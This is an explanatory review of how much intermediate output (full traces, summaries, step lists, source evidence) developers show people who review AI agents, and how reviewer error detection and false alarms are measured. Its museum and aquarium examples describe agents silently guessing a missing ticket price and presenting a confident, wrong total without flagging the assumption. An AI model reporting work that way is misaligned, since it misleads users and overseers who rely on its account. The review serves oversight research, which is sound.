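# How much intermediate output to show the human reviewers of multi-step AI systems

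## What a reviewer can be shown, and how its value is measured

A *multi-step AI system* works in stages, with later stages using what earlier ones produced. It may write a plan, search the web, run a calculation and check a draft before a person sees anything. Most current examples are *agents*, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, such as opening web pages or editing files, with little human direction. *Intermediate output* is everything the system produces before its final result, including plans, reasoning text, retrieved documents, partial answers and tool calls (requests to other software, such as a search engine). The *reviewer* is the person who judges, approves, grades or corrects what the system did. The amount of intermediate output that developers choose to show affects which errors the reviewer finds and how long the review takes.

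### How an early error reaches the result

Intermediate output matters to a reviewer because later stages build on earlier ones. Take an invented example. A family of two adults and two children plans four visits to a museum this year and asks an agent whether an annual family pass would cost less than day tickets. The agent works in six steps:

1. It finds the museum's website.
2. It reads the price of the family pass, $280.
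3. It reads the adult day price, $24.
4. It looks for the child day price, fails to find it, and guesses $16.
5. It multiplies. One visit costs $80, so four visits cost $320.
6. It reports that the pass saves the family $40.

The museum actually charges $5 for a child. Four visits on day tickets would cost $232, so the family loses $48 by following the advice. Steps 5 and 6 add no mistakes, since the arithmetic is right and the report is tidy. The system made the guess at step 4, and by step 6 the guess is hidden in a total.

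Something very close to this happened in a study by Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026). Employees of a large technology firm used a web-browsing agent to compare annual passes with day tickets for the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent had estimated a youth price that it could not find. Three people noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer. The pattern is common enough to appear in a checklist for evaluating agents, *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), which directs evaluators to look for a tool failure followed by an unacknowledged assumption, and for later steps that build on it.

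*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) measured how much harder an error gets to detect as it moves through the stages, using an AI checker in place of people. Singh and Pawar chained four AI agents (researcher, analyst, writer, reviewer) to turn company filings into financial reports, and planted 346 wrong figures just after the first stage. GPT-4o, a language model, then checked the output of each stage for suspicious claims. It caught 72.0% of the planted errors at the first stage and 50.9% at the last. In the paper's example, a false figure for Boeing's cost of goods sold ($71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion) leads to a calculated 8.3% yearly increase, then to a sentence about cost pressures, and the last agent approves the report.

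The models in that experiment are now old, and the checker had no source documents to compare against, so the exact percentages probably don't carry over to human reviewers. The mechanism probably does, because a wrong price is easier to check than a wrong conclusion. Errors don't always persist through later steps, though. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) models systems in which later agents may amplify, weaken or correct an error.

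### Six displays

A *trace* is the record of intermediate output that a reviewer sees on screen, and a *full trace* is one that nobody has shortened or edited. The table lists six things a developer could show the parent who asked about the museum.

| Display | What the parent sees | What it reveals about the guess |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | "The family pass saves you $40." | Nothing |
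| Summary | A short paragraph: the agent compared the pass with day tickets for four people over four visits | Nothing, unless the summary happens to mention it |
| List of steps | Six short lines, the fourth reading "Looked up child ticket price" | That a search took place, but not that it failed |
| Full trace | Every search, every page, every tool call and all the reasoning text, including one sentence that settles on $16 | Everything, if the parent reaches that sentence |
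| Source evidence only | Screenshots of the pages with the pass price and the adult price | A gap: no screenshot has a child price on it |
| Requirements and assumptions | A checklist (right museum, four visits, two adults, two children) and the line "Assumed child day price: $16" | The guess itself |

The last row's apparent advantage depends on something having recognised the guess as an assumption and put it on the list. The same goes for the summary. Any display short of the full trace requires someone or something to choose what matters, and that choice can leave out a line the reviewer needs. Developers can also combine displays. A *drill-down* display, for example, opens with an overview and lets the reviewer call up the detail behind any part.

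Researchers compare these options directly. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), for instance, randomly assigned participants to different displays, including the answer alone, the answer with a summary of the reasoning, and the answer with the reasoning text.

Commercial products vary a lot in what they show. Staufer, Feng and colleagues reviewed the public documentation of 30 widely used agents for *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. Ten provided detailed action traces with visible reasoning, and six showed summarised reasoning without detailed tool traces. Twelve offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user hit a usage limit.

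A full trace in the strict sense may not be available. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a documentation page for developers who build on its Claude models, no setting returns the model's raw reasoning text. Developers can get a summary written by a different model, but newer models return no reasoning text by default. A reviewer of such a system could still read every tool call and every retrieved page, but at most a summary of the reasoning.

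### Three reviewing jobs

What helps one reviewer may be useless to another, because people review AI output for different reasons and under different conditions.

The *user* asked for the result and must accept or reject it. In the museum case this is the parent, who has perhaps a minute or two and $48 at stake. For other users the stakes are a wrong payment or a deleted file. If checking the answer takes longer than looking up the prices, the agent has saved the parent no time. Each task has one result to review, but an agent that asks permission before sensitive actions can add dozens of small decisions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts, and suggests that manual review can become a habit. Anthropic published that figure while arguing for fewer prompts, and most of the prompts were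 likely for safe, routine commands, so it doesn't prove carelessness. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, add that the user has two roles at once, pursuing a goal while overseeing the system that pursues it.

A *grader* judges outputs so that a developer can train or evaluate a model. Graders typically work through a long queue of similar items, with limited time for each. They aren't paying for the museum visit themselves, and no single verdict matters much, but a pattern of bad verdicts does. If graders keep approving neat totals that rest on guessed prices, training rewards guessing, and the model guesses more for every later user. Mitchell and colleagues warn of this kind of loop, in which poor oversight feeds back into the models.

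An *auditor* inspects the record afterwards. Suppose the museum agent has advised ten thousand families and some of them have complained. The auditor may have days or weeks, but cannot read ten thousand full traces, so must choose which runs to open. The organisation that ran the agent has the most at stake. The auditor also depends on the record being complete, which a user watching the agent work can partly check by eye. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) lists the evidence that different claims require. To check that an agent followed a policy, an auditor needs the text and version of the policy in force at the time, and the claim counts as undecidable if the record lacks a required field. To check that the logs are complete, the auditor needs a second record that the agent does not write. In the museum case, the auditor would want the ticket page as it stood on the day the agent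 gave its advice. Without it, the auditor may be unable to tell whether the agent guessed a price or read one that the museum has since taken down.

### Errors found and false alarms

Most of the useful measures come from signal detection theory, which describes how well people tell a signal from background noise. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who oversee AI. The signal in this setting is an error in the output. The standard formulas, which *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) sets out for recommender systems, then become:

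$$\text{errors found} = \frac{\text{wrong outputs that the reviewer flags}}{\text{all wrong outputs}}$$

$$\text{false alarm rate} = \frac{\text{right outputs that the reviewer flags}}{\text{all right outputs}}$$

A *false alarm* is a report of an error in output that has none. Studies need to measure both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate because, as *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out, a reviewer who rejected everything would detect every error. Some experiments cannot rule out this behavior. In *From Review to Reuse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) selected only agent runs that contained an error, either in the agent's work or in the instructions it received, so a participant who distrusted every run would have earned a perfect score.

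Signal detection theory also separates a reviewer's *sensitivity*, the ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones, from their *criterion*, how suspicious they must be before they flag something. A display might change either one. If a new display raises the share of errors found from 50% to 70% but also raises the false alarm rate from 10% to 30%, reviewers may just be flagging outputs more readily.

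### Reliance, and why accuracy can mislead

*Overreliance* means accepting AI output that is wrong, and *underreliance* means rejecting output that is right. When the reviewer only has to accept or reject, each missed error is a case of overreliance and each false alarm is a case of underreliance. The counts can differ when the reviewer also has to locate the error. For example, a parent who rejects the museum answer because the pass price looks out of date has avoided overreliance but has not found the guess at step 4.

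Many studies report overall accuracy, the share of all outputs that the reviewer judged correctly. That figure can hide a large change. In the made-up table below, one person reviews the same ten outputs with two displays, and bold marks the mistaken verdicts.

| Output | In fact | Verdict with display A | Verdict with display B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | Accept | Accept |
| 2 | Right | Accept | Accept |
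| 3 | Right | Accept | Accept |
| 4 | Right | Accept | Accept |
| 5 | Right | **Reject** | Accept |
| 6 | Right | **Reject** | Accept |
| 7 | Wrong | Reject | Reject |
| 8 | Wrong | Reject | **Accept** |
| 9 | Wrong | Reject | **Accept** |
| 10 | Wrong | **Accept** | **Accept** |

Accuracy is seven out of ten with either display. With display A, the reviewer finds three of the four errors but raises two false alarms. With display B, the reviewer finds only one error but raises no false alarms. Which display is better depends on the job. False alarms might be the bigger problem for ticket prices, while missed errors would be the bigger problem for payments or medical advice.

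Accuracy also depends on how often the system is right. If 95 outputs in 100 are right, a reviewer who accepts everything without reading scores 95% but finds no errors. Accuracy therefore becomes less useful as a measure of reviewers as systems improve.

Raees and Papangelis (2026) make the same complaint about accuracy in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments on how people rely on AI advice. Sixteen of the experiments reported accuracy, thirteen measured overreliance and eight measured underreliance, even though Raees and Papangelis had chosen experiments that tried to measure appropriate reliance. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that other researchers measure neither kind of reliance and test only whether a person and an AI together do better than the person alone.

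In most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis cover, people answer a question, see the AI's advice, then answer again. Researchers can then distinguish people who drop their own correct answer for the AI's wrong one from people who would have made the same mistake unaided. This design fits multi-step systems less well, since the parent delegates the museum question to avoid having to work out the answer first.

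### Confidence, time and workload

*Calibration* is the match between how confident reviewers are and how often they are right. As *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) explains, a perfectly calibrated person who reports 70% confidence across a set of judgements is right about 70% of the time. Overconfidence is confidence that exceeds accuracy. Calibration matters here because a confident reviewer stops looking. If a long trace makes the parent surer of the $40 saving without improving their judgement, it has done harm that measuring accuracy alone would not reveal.

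*Time* is usually measured in minutes per output. *Workload* is the mental effort that a task demands, and researchers mostly measure it with the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire on which people rate factors such as mental demand, time pressure and frustration. Because workload is self-reported, it can differ from what the time measurements suggest. For example, a reviewer may work faster with one display and still find it more tiring.

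### Two opposed expectations

One expected benefit of showing intermediate output is that reviewers can catch errors the final result hides. A reviewer who sees only "$40" cannot tell that the child price was guessed, and Mitchell and colleagues argue that reviewing outputs alone cannot reliably catch agents' errors. A study by Wu and colleagues fits this expectation. Participants judged the run correctly in 1 of 10 sessions when they checked only the final output, and in 17 of 23 when they cross-checked sources of information, such as the instructions against the output. Participants chose how to check, so part of that gap may be because more careful people checked more.

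The opposite expectation is that more output makes the error harder to find. Mitchell and colleagues also argue that agents produce intermediate output faster than people can meaningfully review it. Participants in the aquarium study complained that the reasoning text, plans and screenshots were wordy and repetitive. The feared outcome is *information overload*, in which added information lowers the quality of a reviewer's judgement because the reviewer runs out of attention or time. A full trace of the museum task might run to several hundred lines, only one of which contains the guess, and a parent with two minutes may well give up before reaching it.

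## Theory: when more information should help and when it should hurt

### What an ideal reviewer gains

Extra information can never make an ideal reviewer's decisions worse. The statistician David Blackwell proved a general version of this. His *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) refers to sources of information as experiments. One experiment is more informative than another if a person who observes it can match any result that the other makes possible, in every decision problem and however serious each kind of mistake is. This holds whenever someone could produce the poorer experiment from the richer one by discarding detail or adding random noise. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) removed a restriction to experiments with finitely many outcomes.

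A summary written from a full trace is a poorer experiment in this sense. The parent with the full museum trace could write the same summary and decide from that alone. So the full trace cannot leave an ideal parent worse off, whether they care more about missed errors or false alarms.

The result doesn't rank every pair of displays. Nobody could reconstruct the screenshots of the price pages from the six-line list of steps, or the list from the screenshots, so which is better depends on the decision. The result also doesn't cover summaries that include facts from outside the trace. If a second program looked up the museum's real child price and added it to the summary, the summary could be more useful than the full trace, even to an ideal reader.

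Extra output can do harm only if the reviewer's attention is limited, reading the output or ignoring the irrelevant parts takes effort, or the reviewer weighs the evidence wrongly. *Attention Manipulation* (2017) argues that rules forcing firms to disclose product information can do no harm if attention is unlimited, but that when it is limited, attention to one piece of information may crowd out attention to another.

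### When a helpful sender should hold something back

Crowding out can give even a well-meaning sender a reason to withhold information. *Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2020) presents an economic model in which the sender cares only about how good the reader's decision is, while the reader also wants to save effort and can ignore any part of what the sender provides. In this model, full information is always best when the decision involves a single issue, but with several issues the sender can sometimes improve the decision by leaving something out, because the reader then pays attention to something more useful.

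A follow-up by the same economists, *Optimal Attention Management* (2020), works out an example with a teacher and a student. The correct answer to each exam question is "true", "false" or "uncertain", and the student scores more the closer their response is to it. When paying attention takes little enough effort, the teacher should teach everything. When it takes a moderate amount, the student scores higher if the teacher blurs some answers, for instance by presenting some true or false statements as uncertain, because the student then finds the whole lesson worth learning even though it is less exact.

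It's unclear how far this applies to traces. A reviewer who only has to accept or reject a result seems to face a single issue, in which case showing everything would be best under the model. But effort in the model depends on how far the reader's beliefs move, so three hundred lines of irrelevant log would take no effort to read. A real reviewer has to get through those lines to find the relevant one.

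### Whether checking is worth the effort

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) treats overreliance as a choice in which people weigh the effort of each option against what they stand to gain. A person who receives an AI's answer can accept it, redo the task, or check the answer using an explanation. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance only if it makes checking take much less effort than redoing the task.

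Here is the museum example with invented numbers. Suppose the parent thinks the agent has a one in five chance of being wrong, and a wrong answer costs $48. A check that always caught the error would be worth $9.60, or about 19 minutes of the parent's time at $30 an hour. If the parent thinks the agent is wrong one time in fifty, the check is worth 96 cents, or about two minutes. If looking up the ticket prices from scratch takes five minutes, a trace that takes ten minutes to check is not worth opening in either case.

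Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account in five experiments with 731 participants in total. Participants had to work out which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot tests. Some participants also saw the AI's path drawn on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully could catch the error.

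The drawn path made no clear difference to overreliance when mazes were small or medium, but it reduced overreliance when they were large (50 by 50 squares) and took real work to solve alone. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the bonus for each correct maze rose from 1 cent to 50 cents.

The most useful result for designers of traces is that the format of a path affects how well people check it. Participants who received the path as written directions ("left, up, right") beside the maze accepted more wrong answers than those who saw it drawn, and about as many as those who saw no path. Both formats contain the same moves, so the ideal reviewer from Blackwell's theorem would do equally well with either. The difference must come from the effort of following them. In a separate experiment, participants gave up about 19 credits (just under two cents) more to get a drawn path than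 to get a written one, so they valued the easier format, but only slightly.

In an even easier format, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. That is a small sample, though, and a system that could reliably mark its own mistakes could usually correct them instead.

Maze errors are also unusually easy to recognise. Anyone can see that a line crosses a wall, but "$16" looks normal in the museum trace, and the parent would have to notice that no page gave that price. The stakes in the maze task were low too. Vasconcelos and colleagues note that some participants enjoyed the mazes, whereas people who read agent logs probably don't enjoy them.

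### Whether the trace lets anyone verify the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) proposes a stricter condition, that an explanation helps with a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. Fok and Weld draw on the idea of a certificate in computer science, which is evidence that makes a solution quick to check even when it was slow to find. For example, finding a route through a large maze may take an exhaustive search, but checking a drawn route takes time proportional to its length.

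If checking works, even a poor AI can help. In one of their examples, a person labels 80% of images correctly and an AI labels 10% correctly. If the explanations let the person tell exactly when the AI is right, the person can keep those answers, label the rest alone, and reach 82% accuracy.

Many explanations describe how an AI reached its answer without making the answer easier to check. An AI that wrongly classes a film review as positive might highlight the praise for the special effects, which seems plausible even though the review ends by calling the film terrible. By contrast, if an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence that gives his birthplace in a trusted source, the reader needs nothing more to check the answer.

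Fok and Weld sort 29 earlier results by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In all five cases where it did, the person and the AI together beat both the person alone and the AI alone. Twenty-one of the other 24 showed no such gain. In the remaining three, the team did beat both, but it also did so when people saw only the AI's answer and confidence. Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were public, so I would treat this pattern as support for the idea rather than a test of it.

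They also describe a maze problem that resembles many agent tasks. An AI has to pick the nearest of three exits, and it draws only the route to its choice. The route proves that the exit is reachable, but not that it is the nearest. Fok and Weld predict that this drawing would not help, but that the shortest routes to all three exits would. The museum advice is also a comparison, so to verify that the pass is cheaper, the parent needs evidence for the prices of both the pass and the day tickets. A long trace that covers only the pass would not help.

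On this view, an explanation doesn't need to reflect how the system reached its answer, as long as it lets the reader check the answer. Hidden raw reasoning is therefore less of a problem for users, who may be better served by a link to the ticket page, than for auditors. Fok and Weld limit the argument to single decisions and accept that faithful explanations may help people who debug a system or predict how it will behave on new cases.

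To verify a result, reviewers also need to know the task well enough to recognise a correct solution. The same trace might let a specialist verify the result but show a generalist only what happened.

### A worked example: 20 steps in ten minutes

A small model shows how reading costs can turn extra output into a disadvantage. All its numbers are assumptions chosen for illustration.

A trace has 20 steps, and exactly one of them contains an error, with each step equally likely to be the faulty one. The reviewer has 10 minutes and divides them evenly among *k* steps. Each step first takes *s* minutes of orientation, in which the reviewer works out what the step was for and what it refers to. The reviewer spends the rest of the time on that step looking for an error. The number τ (tau) describes how slowly the reviewer finds errors: after τ minutes of checking a faulty step, they have a 63%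 chance of having spotted the problem. The chance of catching the error is then

$$P = \frac{k}{20}\left(1 - e^{-(10/k - s)/\tau}\right)$$

The fraction is the chance that the reviewer reads the faulty step at all. The part in brackets is the chance that they spot the error once they are there. (If orientation uses up all the time for a step, the chance is zero.)

Suppose a generalist needs 0.3 minutes to get oriented and has a τ of 1 minute, while a specialist needs 0.1 minutes and has a τ of 0.5 minutes. The last column sets the generalist's orientation time to zero.

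| Steps read | Generalist | Specialist | Generalist, no orientation cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, chosen at random | 20% | 24% | 22% |
| 10, chosen at random | 25% | 42% | 32% |
| All 20 | 18% | 55% | 39% |
| 5, chosen by a pointer | 57% | 68% | 61% |

The generalist does worse with 20 steps than with 10. Getting oriented in 20 steps takes 6 of the 10 minutes, which leaves 12 seconds to check each step. With 10 steps, the generalist has 42 seconds for each. The specialist needs only 2 minutes to get oriented in the full trace and does best by reading all of it.

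If the reviewer needs no time to get oriented in each step, the chance of catching an error rises with every step added, because the first few seconds on a step are the most productive and are best spread widely. The harm from showing more output in this model therefore comes from the fixed orientation time for each step the reviewer opens, and a time limit alone would not cause it.

The benefit of a shorter trace also depends on the reviewer trying to read everything. A generalist who received all 20 steps but read a random 10 would still have a 25% chance. A shorter trace helps reviewers who don't know when to skip steps, or who can't because the display makes them scroll through them all.

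Choosing the right steps to show matters far more than showing fewer. The *pointer* in the last row is any method that selects five steps to show, such as an automatic checker, with an assumed 70% chance of including the faulty step. This more than doubles the generalist's best result. A weaker pointer that includes the faulty step 45% of the time would still raise the generalist from 25% to 37%, but it would lower the specialist from 55% to 44% if the specialist checked only the selected steps. This resembles the expertise reversal effect in education research, where guidance that helps novices can hinder experts.

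#### False alarms add up

So far the model counts only errors caught. Suppose the reviewer also has a 2% chance of mistaking any sound step for a faulty one. Over 20 steps, the chance of at least one such mistake is

$$1 - 0.98^{20} \approx 33\%$$

so one in three correct traces would look faulty. With 10 steps the figure is 18%, and with 5 it is about 10%.

These rates matter most when errors are rare. If 10 traces in 100 contain an error, a specialist who reads every step catches five or six of those errors but also rejects about 30 of the 90 correct traces. With the stronger pointer, the specialist catches about seven errors and rejects about nine correct traces. These figures may overstate the pointer's benefit, since people might become more suspicious of any step that a checker has picked out.

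#### What the model leaves out

The model treats steps as unrelated, but they usually are related. In the museum trace, the guessed $16 first appears at step 4 and is used in the multiplication at step 5, so the parent has two chances to question it. But if the selection shown to the parent leaves out step 4, step 5 could look sound.

The model assumes that reading a step can waste a reviewer's time but never mislead them. In practice, fluent reasoning text may persuade a reviewer that a wrong step is right, which would make long traces worse than the table suggests. The model also leaves out errors of omission, such as a search that the agent should have run but didn't. Finally, it fixes review time at 10 minutes, but the maze experiments suggest that people put in more effort when a correct answer is worth more.

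### Measuring how people respond, then choosing the display

To use such a model, a developer would have to replace the assumed numbers with measurements. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) shows how to do this for a much simpler display, a single number giving the AI's estimate of the probability that a statement is true. The designer decides which statements the AI classifies on its own, which go to people, and how much of the AI's estimate those people see.

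The method depends on a curve, V(x), the share of statements that people classify correctly when they see probability x. Agarwal and colleagues call it a *sufficient statistic*, meaning that the designer needs no other fact about human behaviour. The curve already includes the effects of people being lazy, biased or badly informed.

To estimate V, the designer shows participants the exact probabilities, records how often the participants are right, and fits a smooth curve. The designer can then predict accuracy for untested displays. A less detailed display merges several groups of statements and shows their average probability, so its predicted accuracy is the value of V at that average.

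Whether it is better to show exact probabilities or hide some detail depends on the shape of V. By the estimates from their experiment, people who saw a probability of 24% were right about 73% of the time, and people who saw 81% were right about 79% of the time. With equal numbers of both kinds of statement, showing the two probabilities separately gives an average accuracy of 76%. If the designer merges them and shows 52.5% for all, accuracy falls to about 63%. When V curves upward at both ends like this, showing the exact number is always best. In other settings, a confident AI might make people stop working, which could bend the curve the other way and make it better to hide some detail.

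The prediction requires one strong assumption, that people respond only to the probability a display conveys. A display of 70% must affect them the same way whether every statement it is shown for has a 70% chance of being true, or half have a 50% chance and half have a 90% chance.

#### The fact-checking experiment

In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia. They could see GPT-4o's exact probability for each statement and search the web. Agarwal and colleagues had calibrated the probabilities against statements already labelled true or false. People were right on 73.5% of statements, almost the same as the AI alone (73.3%).

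Despite this similarity, people were more accurate than the AI when it was unsure and less accurate when it was confident. When the AI's probability was 50%, no better than a coin toss, people were right 62% of the time. From the curve, Agarwal and colleagues calculated that the best policy was to let the AI decide whenever its probability was below 33% or above 69%, and to let people decide the rest with the AI's exact probability shown. They then tested this policy and four others on new participants.

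| Who decides | What people see | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest | Exact probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest | Only the average for the statements they receive | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything | Exact probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything | One of three levels | 73.2% | 72.5% |
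| People decide everything | Only the overall share of true statements | 67.3% | 68.9% |

The predictions were close to the results. (The 73.5% is the first-stage result itself.) The largest error was in the bottom row, probably because statements that were easy for the AI were also somewhat easier for people. This slightly violates the assumption that people's accuracy depends only on the average probability.

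When people had to decide every case, seeing the AI's estimate helped, but showing it as one of three levels worked as well as showing the exact number. When the AI could decide the cases it was confident about alone, showing people its estimate for the rest added almost nothing. The preferred policy is full disclosure, but its measured benefit over a much simpler display was close to zero.

The experiment also separates two of the possible causes of harm, reduced effort and wrong weighting of information. People worked less when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement rated 100% than on one rated 50%, but this did little damage to accuracy. Wrong weighting did more. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting people's overconfidence in their own information would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their neglect of the AI's information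 would add 0.1. In an earlier study, professional radiologists neglected the AI's information but were not overconfident in their own. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities better but distrust outside advice, though this is a guess from two studies that differ in much more than expertise.

GPT-5.6 Sol, a better model from 2026 that could search the web, reached 86.4% accuracy on its own. The best policy would still send 13.9% of statements to people, but this would raise predicted accuracy by less than half a percentage point over using the AI alone. If people decided every case after seeing the AI's exact probability, predicted accuracy would fall to 83.0%. These predictions assume that people would respond to the newer model's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's.

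Applying the method to traces would be harder. A probability takes a second to read, so the experiment involves almost none of the orientation time that drives the results of the 20-step model. Reviewers can also combine the evidence in a trace with what they already know, and Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that a single probability may then omit something important. A developer could still attach a calibrated probability of error to each step, measure how reviewers respond to it, and use it as the pointer that the generalist in the 20-step model needed.

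## Simulator experiments with operators of automated systems

Designers of drones, autopilots and control rooms have also had to decide how much a machine should show its operator. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have tested the options in simulators. They varied *transparency*, meaning how much the operator can see of what the automation is doing and why. Their experiments provide the strongest evidence for showing more, because added information usually helped operators and rarely made the work feel harder.

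### The transparency model

Many of these experiments use a model that Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) proposed at the US Army Research Laboratory in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (SAT). Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening in a changing situation, what it means and what may come next. The model lists what a display should show about an agent to support that grasp. The right-hand column below applies it to the museum agent.

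| Level | What the display shows | Museum example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's state, goals and proposed action | "Compared the family pass with day tickets for four visits. Proposal: buy the pass." |
| 2 | Its reasons, and the constraints it considered | "Adult price $24, from the ticket page. Child price not found, so assumed $16." |
| 3 | The outcome it expects, and how uncertain that is | "Expected saving: $40. If a child ticket costs less than $11, day tickets are cheaper." |

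Chen and colleagues suggested that an operator in a hurry might need only the proposed action and its expected outcome. They expected workload to rise with the amount of information shown, and recommended simple, integrated displays to limit the increase. They also thought a good display of an unreliable agent should lower the operator's trust in it, so transparency would not always raise trust.

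### Results by type of task

The main review of this work is van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir's *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (2022). They narrowed 1,714 database records to 17 experimental studies. Nine had military settings and eight used the SAT model. Every study compared displays that gave different amounts of information.

In six studies, participants responded to an agent's proposals, which is the closest match to a user who accepts or rejects an AI's result. Three of these found that people with more information accepted more of the right proposals and rejected more of the wrong ones, while one found no effect on these decisions. None found a change in workload. Two studies found that more information sped up responses, one found that it slowed them and one found no difference.

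Five studies asked participants to supervise an agent and step in when necessary. More information tended to improve awareness and performance, and sometimes reduced workload. It increased self-rated workload in only one study, in which participants supervised a robot on a track. The researchers attributed the increase to the extra text participants had to read.

The results were unclear in the remaining six studies, where participants only monitored the agent. Most of these studies therefore did not measure performance. One found better awareness, but participants also looked at the display for longer at a time, which suggests that the display took more effort to process.

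Van de Merwe and colleagues could count only the direction of each result, because the studies reported their statistics too differently to pool. Samples ranged from 10 to 176 people, and 12 of the 17 studies used students or other non-experts.

They also mention an earlier review that found a possible sign of higher workload in pupil size, which tends to increase with mental effort. That evidence came from one study, and most of the 17 studies found no rise in workload by any measure. But an unchanged workload doesn't prove that people absorbed the extra information easily, because they may have ignored some of it.

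### Plans for unmanned vehicles

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado et al., 2016) reports one of the most favourable results. Participants directed a group of unmanned vehicles with help from an agent that recommended a plan and a backup for each mission. Each participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency.

The agent's first choice was wrong in three of the eight missions because of outside information, such as intelligence reports or the commander's intentions. Performance and trust rose with each level of transparency, but response time and workload did not, whether workload was self-reported or measured objectively.

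### When one more fact made people worse

Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, found a much less regular pattern. Each participant supervised a simulated convoy of three vehicles while an agent called RoboLeader suggested detours around possible hazards. The participants also watched camera feeds for threats and answered questions from their commander. Over three missions, each person received 18 suggestions, six of which were wrong.

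Participants could catch the wrong suggestions by paying attention to the commander's messages. For example, a message might report that a hazard had cleared, making the detour unnecessary.

Wright and colleagues assigned 20 people to each of three displays. The first showed only RoboLeader's suggestion, the second added the reason for it, and the third also showed how old the underlying information was (for example, four hours). A second experiment repeated the comparison with 60 new people, who also received information about hazards on the proposed detour. RoboLeader's reasons were longer here because they covered both routes.

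The table converts the average results into the measures used for reviewers. The last column is *d′* ("d-prime"), a standard measure of sensitivity:

$$d' = z(\text{errors found}) - z(\text{false alarm rate})$$

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. The values are approximate because they come from group averages.

| Experiment | Display | Errors found | False alarm rate | d′ |
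|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: hazards on current route | Suggestion only | 46% | 7% | 1.4 |
| 1 | Suggestion and reason | 81% | 9% | 2.2 |
| 1 | Suggestion, reason and age | 56% | 6% | 1.7 |
| 2: hazards on both routes | Suggestion only | 83% | 31% | 1.5 |
| 2 | Suggestion and reason | 85% | 32% | 1.5 |
| 2 | Suggestion, reason and age | 75% | 26% | 1.3 |

In the first experiment, showing the reason greatly increased the share of errors people found, with no significant change in false alarms. Adding the age of the information reversed most of that gain. Reading time probably doesn't explain this, since the addition was only a few words. Self-reported workload and pupil size also didn't differ significantly between displays. Wright and colleagues think the age made the situation more ambiguous, which led people to defer to the agent. If so, people weighed the information badly.

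Participants who saw the reason without its age found the most errors but gave RoboLeader the lowest usability ratings. They also trusted it less than participants who saw both. A developer who chose a display based on users' preferences could therefore have chosen one with which they found fewer errors.

In the second experiment, the differences in errors found between displays were not statistically significant. Comparing the two experiments is riskier because Wright and colleagues recruited the participants separately. Still, people who saw only the suggestion found far more errors in the second experiment than in the first, and also rejected far more good suggestions. Their ability to tell good suggestions from bad ones (d′) hardly changed, so the extra information about hazards seems only to have made them more suspicious.

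### Fewer good suggestions rejected, but no more errors found

Reviews published since 2022 mostly agree that transparency helps, but they report exceptions. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) cites reviews and meta-analyses that link transparency to more accurate use of automation, with no increase in time or workload. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025) notes higher workload and slower decisions under some conditions. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023) notes that more transparency has sometimes made people less accurate by making them more willing to agree with the advice.

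In *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025), a program recommended one of two unmanned vehicles for each mission and was right 80% of the time. The basic display showed how much weight the program gave to travel time, fuel use and the risk of discovery. The fuller display also showed which vehicle it rated better on each measure, with bar charts of the scores and symbols for conditions such as rain.

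The program's mistakes came from missing one of these conditions or miscalculating its effect. Both kinds were visible in the fuller display. For instance, if the program had overlooked rain, the rain symbol would appear on the map but not on the chart.

In the first experiment, with 73 students, participants wrongly rejected 12% of good recommendations with the basic display and 8% with the fuller one. They did not catch more bad recommendations with the fuller display. In a second experiment, with 88 students, participants also rejected fewer good recommendations with the fuller display, and there was no clear change in the errors they caught.

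Tatasciore and colleagues then pooled six of their own experiments, including these two. On average, the fuller display led to faster decisions, lower workload, higher trust and fewer rejections of good recommendations. It did not increase the share of errors found, and it made people more inclined to agree with the program. It therefore reduced underreliance but not overreliance, which helps a user who would otherwise reject good recommendations but offers little to an auditor whose job is to find mistakes.

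These experiments measured error detection less precisely than false alarms, because each person saw only ten bad recommendations per display, compared with forty good ones. They could have missed a small improvement in detection.

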